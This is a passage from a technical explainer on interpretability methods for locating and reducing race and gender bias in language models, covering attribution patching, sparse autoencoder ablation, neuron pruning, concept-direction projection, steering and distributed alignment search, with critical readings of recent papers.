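Patching the top 1% of edges also reduced the models' accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by between 7% and 64%. The researchers conclude that the bias shares pathways with general language ability. However, patching random edges did about as much damage, so the result may show only that replacing this many connections breaks a model.

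Next, they fine-tuned the models to reduce the bias, ranked the edges again and compared the top 300 before and after. In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the top edges remained. In Llama-3, none of the top ingroup edges remained, but 84% did when the ranking used ingroup and outgroup prompts together. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with these prompts, also changed the rankings. Llama-3 kept only about half of its top edges, and Llama-2 kept 2% of its ingroup edges. The Llama-3 result is therefore not good evidence that the bias moved elsewhere, and a ranking from before fine-tuning is a poor guide to where to intervene afterwards, whatever the training was for.

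### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for more specific units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that approximates an activation h as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector b is constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation, but training keeps most f values at zero on any given token. Attribution works as before, with f in place of a neuron's value.

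Ablating a feature sets its strength f to zero, which subtracts f times its direction d from the activation. If f is 3 and d is (0.6, 0.8), ablation subtracts (1.8, 2.4). Zero is a more natural replacement for a feature than for a neuron, because a feature is normally inactive, while a neuron may rarely be near zero. The SAE only approximates the activation, so if a researcher inserts the edited approximation without adding back what the SAE missed, the model loses that information too.

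In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller tested whether ablating features could reduce stereotypes without making a model worse at recognizing demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B 523 prompts, each listing eight names or professions to pair with a label. There were five tasks:

- matching names with race
- matching names with gender
- matching professions with race
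- matching professions with gender
- matching professions with education

The name tasks have correct answers. When the model wrote the label after the name, it labeled race correctly 94.9% of the time and gender 87.3% of the time. The race and gender labels it gave to professions reflect stereotypes. The correct education label depends on the job.

Shan and Mueller chose the top 100 features in each layer in two ways. The attribution method used integrated gradients with a zero baseline to find features that affected the predicted word. The correlation method found features whose activity rose or fell with a demographic label. The researchers measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's answers and a reference distribution, which was an equal split for race and gender and US labor statistics for education.

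| Features related to | Chosen by | Change in the corresponding bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (from names) | Attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Gender (from names) | Attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Education | Attribution | +75.5% | |
| Education | Correlation | −30.7% | |

The gender effect was small. If a model labels a profession female 90% of the time, a 6% fall in KL divergence lowers that to about 89%. Most professions hardly changed. The race effect was larger but uneven, as bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

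Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms. The name results support this, although it is surprising that removing these features barely affected name accuracy, since the researchers had selected them for their influence on the labels for *names*. Another possible explanation is that other features supply the same information, or that the model became less confident without changing its answers. The separation also depends on the selection method. Ablating features that correlated with race on the profession task lowered name accuracy by 14.5% and hardly reduced bias. Using only features that appeared on both lists could raise race bias by more than 95%.

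The education results show most clearly how ablation can go wrong. After ablation by attribution, the model answered "Bachelor's" more often regardless of profession. Its answers for teachers went from a mixture of degrees to all Bachelor's, and its answers for counselors went from mostly Master's to mostly Bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". The ablation seems to have removed what the model used to tell professions apart, leaving it with the most common answer.

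Ablating the correlated features instead brought the answers closer to the labor statistics. The attribution scores gave no indication of this difference. The ablation that raised education bias also reduced gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4%, so a researcher who checked only gender and race would have considered it a success.

### Large activation differences are not enough

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, rank neurons without using gradients. They run pairs of prompts such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought", and average each neuron's activation over the tokens of each prompt. The score is the size of the difference, averaged over pairs:

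BiasScore = average of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

Attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying its change in activation by the gradient. BiasScore uses only the absolute value of the change, so it can't distinguish a neuron that affects the answer from one that doesn't, or a neuron that increases bias from one that reduces it. Suppose one neuron changes by 3 with a gradient of 0.01, and another changes by −0.1 with a gradient of 5. The first neuron's BiasScore is 30 times higher, although its estimated effect is 0.03 and the other's is −0.5.

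Martra and colleagues set the top-ranked neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is "unknown". Its disambiguated questions do. A positive score means that the model leans toward the stereotype. These are the results for religion:

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Bias on ambiguous questions | Bias on disambiguated questions |
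|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced the bias on ambiguous questions, but removing 40 increased it. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the neuron scores having no sign, which means they don't distinguish neurons that raise the bias from neurons that lower it. If the neurons' effects add up, the first five raised the bias by 1.66 points and the next 35 lowered it by 3 points. In the larger model, removing 20 neurons reversed the bias on disambiguated questions, from toward the stereotype to against it.

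The explanation is plausible, but chance may account for some of the changes. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% is a net difference of ten answers. Removing random sets of 5 and 40 neurons would show how much the score changes by chance.

The generated text also became less hostile in some cases and more hostile in others. After the researchers removed five neurons selected for race, a police officer approaching a Black man said "I'm going to have to search you" instead of "I'm going to shoot you." Removing the same neurons made a story about a Latino family's new neighbors openly hostile.

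The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on general tests. Martra and colleagues take this as evidence that bias and general ability use separable circuits. But the 40 neurons removed are only 0.03% of the total, and removing any other 40 might also do little harm.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to attribute bias in two directions. The forward method gives the model a stereotyped description, such as "sensitive person", asks for the person's gender, and finds neurons that make the model more certain of one group. The backward method, which is closer to a demographic substitution, states the gender, asks the model to choose among stereotyped words, and finds neurons that increase the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' answers.

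Both methods score each neuron using integrated gradients from zero to its actual value, then select the neurons with the highest positive scores. These neurons should increase bias, and neurons that reduce it rank at the bottom. The researchers then fix the selected neurons at a constant value. A score's sign doesn't show which group benefits, because both measures can increase in favor of either group.

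On StereoSet, another bias benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B chose the stereotyped gender option 77% of the time before the change, 69% after the forward method and 70% after the backward method. An unbiased model would score 50%. On WinoBias, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers fell from 25 points to 5 with the forward method and 1 with the backward method. Accuracy on BBQ's disambiguated questions fell by about 2 points. Lin and colleagues repeated the StereoSet test with 50 random selections of neurons. Their forward method reduced bias more than the random selections did in all four categories, but slightly lowered language quality in one of them.

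This is better evidence of a useful intervention than Fairness Pruning provides, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the sign, because the two methods also differ in their use of gradients, their models and where they intervene. Lin and colleagues' "neurons" are the numbers in the last vector before the model computes a score for each word. As with patching at the final token, reducing bias by changing that vector doesn't show where the bias came from.

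### From a screen to confirmed components

Exact checks on the largest estimates are usually enough to find the most important components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B by exactly measuring 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Checking the neurons with the largest estimates identified nearly all of the ten largest effects, though none of the tasks involved demographics.

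The estimates for the other neurons were less accurate, and many of their errors had the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore used some of the measurements on a sample that covered both large and small estimates, then shifted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the sample's median error. This cut the overall error by 17% to 26%. Basing the correction on the top-ranked neurons instead usually made the estimates worse, because those neurons were not typical.

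For a demographic swap, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Run attribution patching on half of the prompt pairs, once from the original run and once from the swapped run. Average the estimates for each component *with their signs*, and record how often the sign is the same across pairs.
2. Make separate shortlists of the components that push the answer toward each group. Add any component whose two estimates differ greatly in size, which suggests saturation or an interaction.
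3. Patch the shortlisted components exactly on the other half of the pairs, along with a random sample of low-ranked ones. If several of the low-ranked components have large effects, the screen has probably missed others.
4. Patch the confirmed components together and compare the result with random sets of the same size.

Testing 500 neurons on 100 pairs takes 50,000 runs, or about eight minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Repeating the averages for each occupation is also useful, because a neuron with opposite effects on nursing and engineering résumés might otherwise reach neither shortlist.

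## Measuring the swap along a concept direction

Patching can show that a component's activation affects the answer, but not what the name swap changed in that activation. Replacing Tamika with Emily might change how the activation represents race, how it represents the candidate's competence, or how strongly it already pushes the output toward Yes. Projecting the change in activation onto concept directions can help distinguish these effects.

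### From two averages to a shift

To get a race direction u, the difference between two groups' average activations scaled to length one, a researcher could write 200 short scenarios, half about a Black person and half about a white person, and record the residual stream at one layer, always at the same kind of token. For a new pair of prompts, the shift along this direction is

shift = (swapped activation − original activation) · u

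This equals the projection of the swapped activation minus the projection of the original one. If u is (0.6, 0.8), the original activation is (2, 1) and the swapped one is (1, 3), the projections are

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3

so the shift is 1. But the full difference between the activations is (−1, 2), which has a length of √5, or about 2.24. Subtracting the part along u leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a length of 2. Most of the change therefore lies off the direction, and the projection misses it.

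Here 20% of the squared length lies along u. That is a small share in two dimensions, where a random direction captures half on average. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction captures about 0.05% on average, so 20% would be a large share.

The 2016 work on word embeddings measured a word's gender bias in the same way, by projecting it onto a direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he". *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts a later objection that information about gender is spread over hundreds of directions. A small shift along one direction therefore doesn't show that the swap had little effect.

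Each layer needs its own direction, because a concept may lie along different directions at different depths. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so dividing each shift by the gap between the two group averages at that layer makes shifts easier to compare across layers. A value of 1 means the swap moves the activation as far as the groups differ on average.

The researcher has to measure the shift along a concept direction on new prompts. When the direction is computed from matched original and swapped inputs, like the race vectors of Anderson and colleagues, the average shift on those same pairs is 1 by construction at every layer, even if the direction captures only their wording.

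### Race, competence and the answer

A shift means something different depending on whether the direction represents the attribute, a judgment that the attribute might influence, or the answer.

A direction for the swapped attribute, such as race, will almost always register the swap. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested probes on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" in six models. The AUC, the chance that a random example from one group scores above a random example from the other, was close to 1 throughout. This result shows only that the words differ, as would a race direction that separates "Tamika" from "Todd".

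A probe's failure to find the attribute can also mislead. If only 30% of the texts mention gender, a probe that separates those texts perfectly can reach an AUC of at most about 0.76 by Hai and Li's formula, because the other 70% contain nothing to detect. With a small sample, such a probe may look no better than chance, even though the model represents gender clearly whenever a text mentions it.

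A direction for a judgment, such as competence, is more informative. A researcher can build one from descriptions of skilled and unskilled workers that don't mention race. If changing only the candidate's race moves the activation along this direction, the model may be treating race as evidence of competence.

The output direction comes from the model's weights. Apart from normalization, the model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the final activation and a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting the vector for "No" from the vector for "Yes" gives the output direction, and the projection of the final activation onto it, before any rescaling, is the logit difference. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a similar calculation at earlier layers to estimate how adding a direction will change the output, but this leaves out how the remaining layers transform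 the change.

The following shifts at the final token of a résumé prompt are invented. Each is divided by the gap between the relevant groups, which for the answer direction are prompts that get a Yes and prompts that get a No.

| After layer | Race | Competence | Yes minus No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

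Race information appears first, then the projection onto the competence direction changes, and the answer changes last. This order is consistent with race affecting the answer through a stereotype about competence. But the order would be the same if race affected the answer by another route and no later layer used the competence shift.

The directions may also overlap. If the inner product of the race and competence directions is 0.1, a swap that moves the activation by 8 only along the race direction also moves the competence projection by 0.8. We can't tell from the projection alone whether that overlap is the model's stereotype or comes from the prompts used to build the directions.

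### An expertise direction in three models

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used a judgment direction to look for biases that don't appear in a model's answers. They wrote sentences an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years," and sentences a novice might say, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence at a middle layer, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get the direction. A user's expertise score is the projection of the activation at the last token of their self-description onto this direction.

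The prompts contained 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a description of the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." To measure behavior, the researchers calculated the answers' reading level from sentence length and word difficulty.

First they checked that the direction can affect the output. Adding a multiple of the expertise vector to the activations (steering) raised the output's reading level, and subtracting it lowered the level. The scores also mostly made sense, since they were higher when the user's occupation matched the question, higher for adults than for children and, except in Gemma-2-2B, higher for college graduates.

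The scores also varied with attributes that shouldn't matter. Gemma-2-2B's scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B's scores were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, which common stereotypes would not predict. Reading level barely changed with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioral tests underestimate the associations inside these models.

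However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the differences are statistically significant. The text describes systematic differences and calls them biases, but the caption of the figure that plots them reports no significant differences by gender or race. An appendix reports significant differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, several groups and three models, some could be due to chance. The effect of income is clearer, but income also changed the reading level, so a test of behavior can detect that bias too.

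The text and the caption also conflict on what happens when the user states an occupation. The demographic differences shrink according to the text, but they often grow in Gemma-2-9B according to the caption.

Fuentes and Mueller then tested hiring by giving the models 111 résumés for an IT job, each with four names that signaled a Black or white man or woman. They steered at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the share of candidates hired, followed by the average expertise scores without steering.

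| Model | Steered away from expertise | Not steered | Steered toward expertise | Score, rejected | Score, hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 34.84 | 35.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 67.09 | 67.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The direction can clearly change decisions, although steering toward expertise did nothing for Gemma-2-9B. These are the expertise scores by group, with hiring rates in parentheses:

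| Model | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 34.94 (47%) | 35.05 (50%) | 34.91 (49%) | 35.07 (48%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.16 (78%) | 67.01 (78%) | 67.22 (77%) | 67.28 (80%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.167 (95%) | 0.163 (95%) | 0.167 (95%) | 0.164 (95%) |

According to the main text, internal signals that influence hiring differ across groups even though hiring rates don't. But the appendix that contains these numbers reports no significant differences in either, so the hiring experiment doesn't support the claim of a hidden bias.

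It doesn't rule out bias in hiring either. For Gemma-2-2B, the 95% confidence interval around each hiring rate extends about 9 points on either side, so treating the groups as separate samples could miss a 10-point gap. Because all four groups have the same résumés, comparing each résumé with its own swapped version would be more precise. Using the logit difference instead of counting Yes and No answers would also be more precise. A continuous score from inside the model will probably look more sensitive than a count of Yes and No answers, whether or not the model has a bias that its answers don't show.

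The researchers also built a second direction for hiring, by subtracting activations on irrelevant résumés from activations on relevant ones. They chose its layer and token position to maximize the Yes-minus-No difference on 20 of the IT prompts, so it is partly an output direction. In Llama, steering along it raised the hiring rate from 95.3% to 100% one way and lowered it to 2.7% the other. In Gemma-2-9B, White candidates average slightly higher on the expertise direction (67.25 to 67.09), but Black candidates average higher on the hiring direction (15.97 to 15.44). Someone who tried only one direction might have reported a bias against either group, depending on which one they chose.

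### Does the direction carry the effect of the swap?

A difference in projection is a correlation between the swap and the activation, and it can be irrelevant to the answer. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers compute the logit difference as the inner product of the activation with (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to u. The original activation (2, 1) gives −1 and the swapped activation (1, 3) gives +1, so the swap turns a No into a Yes. The swap also raises the projection onto u from 2 to 3. But changing only the projection to its swapped value gives the activation (2.6, 1.8), and the logit difference is still −1.

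*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this kind of test as subspace activation patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Running it both ways, as with ordinary patching, gives the direction's share of the total effect. (Some methods instead learn the direction by optimizing the result of such patches.)

Fuentes and Mueller don't run this test, but it could still be useful where the total effect is close to zero. If a lower competence score for one group reduces its chances while another route raises them by the same amount, restoring the original score in the swapped run will change the logit difference. If the logit difference stays the same, the model probably doesn't use the difference in scores.

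Steering can move an activation much further than the swap does, so it is not a substitute for measuring the swap. In the reading-level experiments, Fuentes and Mueller added five times the expertise vector, or five times the whole average difference between expert and novice sentences. If a later neuron makes Yes more likely only when the competence projection is above 5, steering from 2 to 7 would activate it, but a swap that moves the projection from 2 to 3 would not.

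Llama's results suggest this matters in practice. Steering Llama toward expertise made it hire more candidates, yet in ordinary runs the rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than the hired ones. There were only 21 rejections, which could come from as few as six résumés. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on attributes such as collaboration and adaptability. But steering away from collaboration lowered the hiring rate only to 85.4%, compared with 41.2% for expertise, so steering and ordinary scores lead to different conclusions about which attribute matters more.

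Even the sign of an effect can depend on the steering strength. At the strength Anderson and colleagues chose, 75, their vector made predictions about defendants more sensitive to race. But the sensitivity fell at strengths up to about 40 before it rose.

Removing a direction from ordinary runs is better evidence, because it tests a signal the model itself produced. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested models that accept both images and text on pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. They scored how strongly the image tokens resembled gendered words at each layer. For florists and hairdressers, the signal leaned female in the middle layers but collapsed near the end, and the models usually guessed "male".

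Subtracting each image token's projection onto a gender direction at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B lowered the share of nurses that the model called female from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. The share of firefighters stayed at 0%. With 20 images per occupation, the change for nurses is seven images, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These images weren't demographic swaps, but the same intervention would work on a pair of résumés.

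A high detection score is a poor reason to pick a direction for a causal test, because the direction that best detects a concept may steer the model weakly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the difference of averages with directions that also account for how much activations vary within each group. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the adjusted directions detected the concept better, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But for truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect at the same level of disruption to unrelated text. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the plain difference.

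### Gender heads in an image encoder

Projection can also help choose components. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied it to the 384 attention heads of a CLIP model, which represents images and text in a shared space. They averaged the vectors for phrases such as "Woman" and "Female person" to get a direction for each demographic group, and did the same for 42 occupations. They then averaged each head's output over the images for each occupation and compared the result with these directions. A head whose output points strongly toward one demographic group is a candidate.

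Four heads were selected for gender, and each one's output was replaced with its average over all images. The table includes the same test with random heads from the same layers. Cramér's V measures how much the predicted occupation depends on gender or age, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Heads replaced | Cramér's V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (gender) | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Four gender heads | 0.362 | 64.72% |
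| Four random heads | 0.381 | 64.16% |
| None (age) | 0.224 | 64.30% |
| Three age heads | 0.222 | 64.50% |
| Three random heads | 0.226 | 63.87% |

The replacement has a small effect on gender bias overall but a large one for doctors. Before the replacement, the model labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Afterward, it labeled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, while the results for male doctors hardly changed. A single head in the last layer produced most of this improvement. But accuracy for actual nurses fell by 5.4 points, so part of the error moved from one occupation to the other.

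For age, the chosen heads had little effect overall and slightly increased the bias for security guards, the occupation with the largest age gap. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age is more spread out than gender, but acknowledge that their ranking method may simply work less well for age.

The comparison with random heads favors the selected heads. To decide how strongly a head had to match a demographic direction, the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds on the same images they used for the final results, and kept the combination that gave the lowest bias without reducing accuracy. The random heads had no such advantage, because the table gives their average over ten draws. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and argue that the search chose only thresholds, not individual heads. Testing the four heads on new images would address this better. Also, replacing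 a head's output removes everything that varies in it, so the experiment supports the choice of heads but doesn't show that their effect comes from the gender direction.

### Controls for a direction

The swap will shift activations somewhat along any direction, so the first step is to compare the shift along the concept direction with shifts along meaningless ones. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A harder test is to shuffle the group labels on the prompts many times, rebuild the direction after each shuffle, and check that the real shift is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues shuffled the gender labels on their reference words, their signal fell by 98%.

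For steering, the random vector should disrupt the model as much as the real one does. Sadeghi and Becker matched the two by the KL divergence each caused on neutral sentences. In one experiment, they steered three models toward "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and with low confidence. The share of "I don't know" answers to these questions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random vector.

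The prompts used to test a probe should differ from its training prompts in more than their exact words. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) trained probes on statements such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." Mentioning the neighbor forces the probe to distinguish the user from other people. The paper then tested the probes on names alone. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names, so the probes had learned more than the words "woman" and "White".

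These probes also responded to occupations. In Qwen3 14B, the gender score for a user's occupation correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in that occupation. The gender projection on a résumé may therefore reflect the job as well as the name. Comparing versions of one résumé that differ only in the name cancels most of the job's effect, but comparing different candidates doesn't.

Finally, the shift should be specific to the race swap and to the concept. As with a same-group donor in patching, changing Tamika to Keisha should move the competence projection much less than changing Tamika to Emily. The race swap should also move that projection more than projections onto unrelated concepts, such as formality. Fuentes and Mueller also built directions for other qualities, including leadership, motivation and creativity, and found most of them very similar to the expertise direction. A shift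 along "expertise" in these models could therefore be a shift in how favorably the model represents the person in general.

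## Learning a subspace that carries race or gender

A race direction built from group averages may have little influence on the model's answer, because the averages are computed without using the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the answer to find a subspace, which can have one dimension or hundreds. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, then uses gradient descent to search for a subspace of the activation there. Copying only the part of the activation in that subspace from one run into another should change the answer just as swapping the names would.

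### Exchanging part of an activation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a tiny network that gives a positive output only if its two inputs, a and b, are both 1:

neuron 1 = 0.94a − 0.34b

neuron 2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1.8

Suppose a = 0 and b = 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if a were 1. Copying neuron 1 from a run where both inputs are 1 raises the output from −1.2 to −0.26, which is still negative, and copying neuron 2 works even less well. Copying either neuron fails because each one mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of neuron values by 20 degrees separates a and b, so the researcher can replace the value of a alone and rotate back. The output is then 0.08, which is correct. DAS learns the rotation from examples.

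In a language model, the exchange is

new activation = target − P(target) + P(source)

where P projects an activation onto the subspace. For a single direction d of length one, this becomes target + ((source − target) · d) d.

In one pair that Nguyen and Tan used with Gemma 2B, Gustavo applies to the University of Michigan with a 3.69 grade point average, seven clubs and three strong recommendation letters, and the model outputs No. When the name on the same application is Mei, it outputs Yes. The source run uses a much weaker application from Mei to Harvard, with a 1.73 average, two clubs and no letters. The exchange has to transfer the influence of the name without that of the grades.

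The numbers below are invented. Activations have two dimensions, and d is (0.8, 0.6). The later layers compute Yes minus No as 0.2 times the activation's first coordinate plus 1.4 times its second, minus 2.5.

| Run | Activation | Projection onto d | Yes minus No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustavo (target) | (−2.6, 1.8) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Mei (source) | (2, −1) | 1 | −3.5 |
| Gustavo, with Mei's value along d | (−1, 3) | 1 | +1.5 |

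The projections differ by 2, so the exchange adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6) to Gustavo's activation. The answer becomes Yes, which matches the effect of changing the name. Copying Mei's whole activation would have given −3.5, because it would have copied her grades as well as her name.

To train the subspace, the researcher records the model's answer to each target application with the source's name substituted in. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace, with the model's weights fixed, to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives this answer after the exchange. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs for which the exchange produces the same answer as changing the name. Nguyen and Tan balanced pairs where changing the name changes the answer with pairs where it doesn't, because otherwise a subspace that did nothing could score well.

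Replacing Gustavo with Mei also changes the likely gender, so a subspace trained on such pairs may carry gender as well as race. Training on pairs like Gustavo and Graciela would instead give a gender subspace.

### The admissions and hiring tasks

Nguyen and Tan's admissions task covers 20 universities and describes each applicant by name, grades, clubs and letters. The hiring task covers 40 jobs and gives each applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. They drew the qualifications at random and used 100 names for each of four races. They tested Llama 3.2 3B as well as Gemma. They chose prompts for which the models' decisions differed by race, so the results don't show how common such a bias is.

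To measure the bias, they get a decision on the same qualifications for each of the four races, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0:

BiasScore = 100 × the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over applications

An application adds 0 to the average if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's BiasScore for admissions was 13.54, so between 27% and 31% of applications got different decisions under different names. Opposite biases can cancel in an acceptance-rate gap but not in this score. However, the score doesn't show which race benefits, and it also counts differences between individual names.

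Telling the models not to discriminate didn't work. When Nguyen and Tan added "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" to the prompt, Gemma's BiasScore for admissions rose to 19.60 and its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage points. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.07. In Llama, the first instruction alone lowered the score from 14.20 to 0.87, but only because the model went from admitting 52% of applicants to admitting 99%. Both models are small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

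### Accuracy by layer and the size of the subspace

Nguyen and Tan searched every layer, both at the name and nearby tokens and at the last three tokens of the prompt. At the final token, Gemma's interchange accuracy in admissions started at chance, reached about 54% at layer 5, then rose quickly to a peak of 85% at layer 10. In hiring it peaked at 84%, at layer 12. Llama's best result was 72% or 74% (the paper gives both), in layers 24 and 25 of 28.

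For Gemma's admissions decisions, exchanging the learned subspace beat exchanging the whole activation at all 20 universities, and both beat a random subspace. The hiring results were less consistent. For some jobs, such as HR specialist, the name rarely changed the decision, so exchanging a random subspace could score well despite having very little effect.

The subspaces that worked best for reducing bias had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. But the averages of four racial groups can differ along at most three directions, so most of a 500-dimensional subspace must hold something else, such as differences between names of the same race or information about the decision itself. Nguyen and Tan found that shrinking the subspace improved debiasing but required more training examples.

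### Averaging the subspace or deleting it

To reduce the bias, they tried two changes at the final token. Averaging replaces the contents of the subspace with their average over all races, and deleting sets them to zero. The table gives the BiasScore, with the overall acceptance rate in parentheses.

| Model and task | No change | Average | Delete | Delete a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
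| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 (55%) | 5.75 (60%) | 2.60 (63%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 (64%) | 5.31 (67%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 (52%) | 9.58 (53%) | 9.48 (40%) | 1.10 (1%) |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 (69%) | 37.84 (57%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (0%) |

Deleting the subspace gives a perfect score in both hiring tasks, because the models then reject everyone. Deleting a random subspace has the same result, so the rejections probably have little to do with race. If the values along some dimension normally range from 4 to 6, averaging sets them to about 5, while deleting sets them to 0, a value the later layers may never have received. Zeroing hundreds of dimensions at once can easily break the model.

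Averaging is safer. It cut Gemma's BiasScore by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, and changed the acceptance rate only slightly. But it made Llama's hiring decisions more biased.

### Other tasks and other prompts

Nguyen and Tan then took the subspace learned from Gemma on the admissions task and used it on hiring, on applications written as a bulleted list, and on applications that state the applicant's race. The table has the same format as before.

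| Applied to | No change | Average the subspace | Delete a random subspace | Average the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 (66%) | 2.67 (70%) | 3.95 (71%) | 20.67 (28%) |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 (41%) | 3.11 (4%) | 6.52 (64%) | 15.19 (33%) |
| Race stated | 22.32 (54%) | 4.83 (74%) | 23.03 (48%) | 5.05 (70%) |

The paper counts hiring as a success, although deleting a random subspace worked nearly as well. On the bulleted list, the bias fell mainly because the model rejected 96% of applicants. When the application stated the race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the subspace.

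Stating the race also moved White applicants from the highest admission rate, which they had with names alone, to the lowest. Gemma admitted only 19% of them, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups. A researcher who finds a subspace with one kind of prompt can't assume that the model treats race the same way in another kind.

Transfer could also work in only one direction. A subspace learned from bulleted lists lowered the BiasScore on ordinary text from 10.94 to 6.44 and hardly changed the acceptance rate. Using the admissions subspace on hiring made Llama accept everyone.

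A lower BiasScore is also weak evidence that a subspace represents race. Gemma's hiring subspace was close to chance at exchanging race in admissions, yet averaging it in that task lowered the BiasScore from 11.91 to 8.32. Nguyen and Tan point out that disturbing part of the race information is enough to weaken a bias, while exchanging race successfully requires a much more exact change.

### Changing the answer by an unused route

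Even high interchange accuracy doesn't show that the model normally uses the subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only neuron 3 both varies with the input and affects the output.

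Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Exchanging the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied neuron 3. The difference in neuron 1 has pushed neuron 2 to a value it never takes in an ordinary run. In a language model, neuron 1 might respond to the spelling of a name, while neuron 2 pushes the output toward Yes but never responds to names. The direction halfway between them would look like a race direction, though neither neuron contributes to the model's bias.

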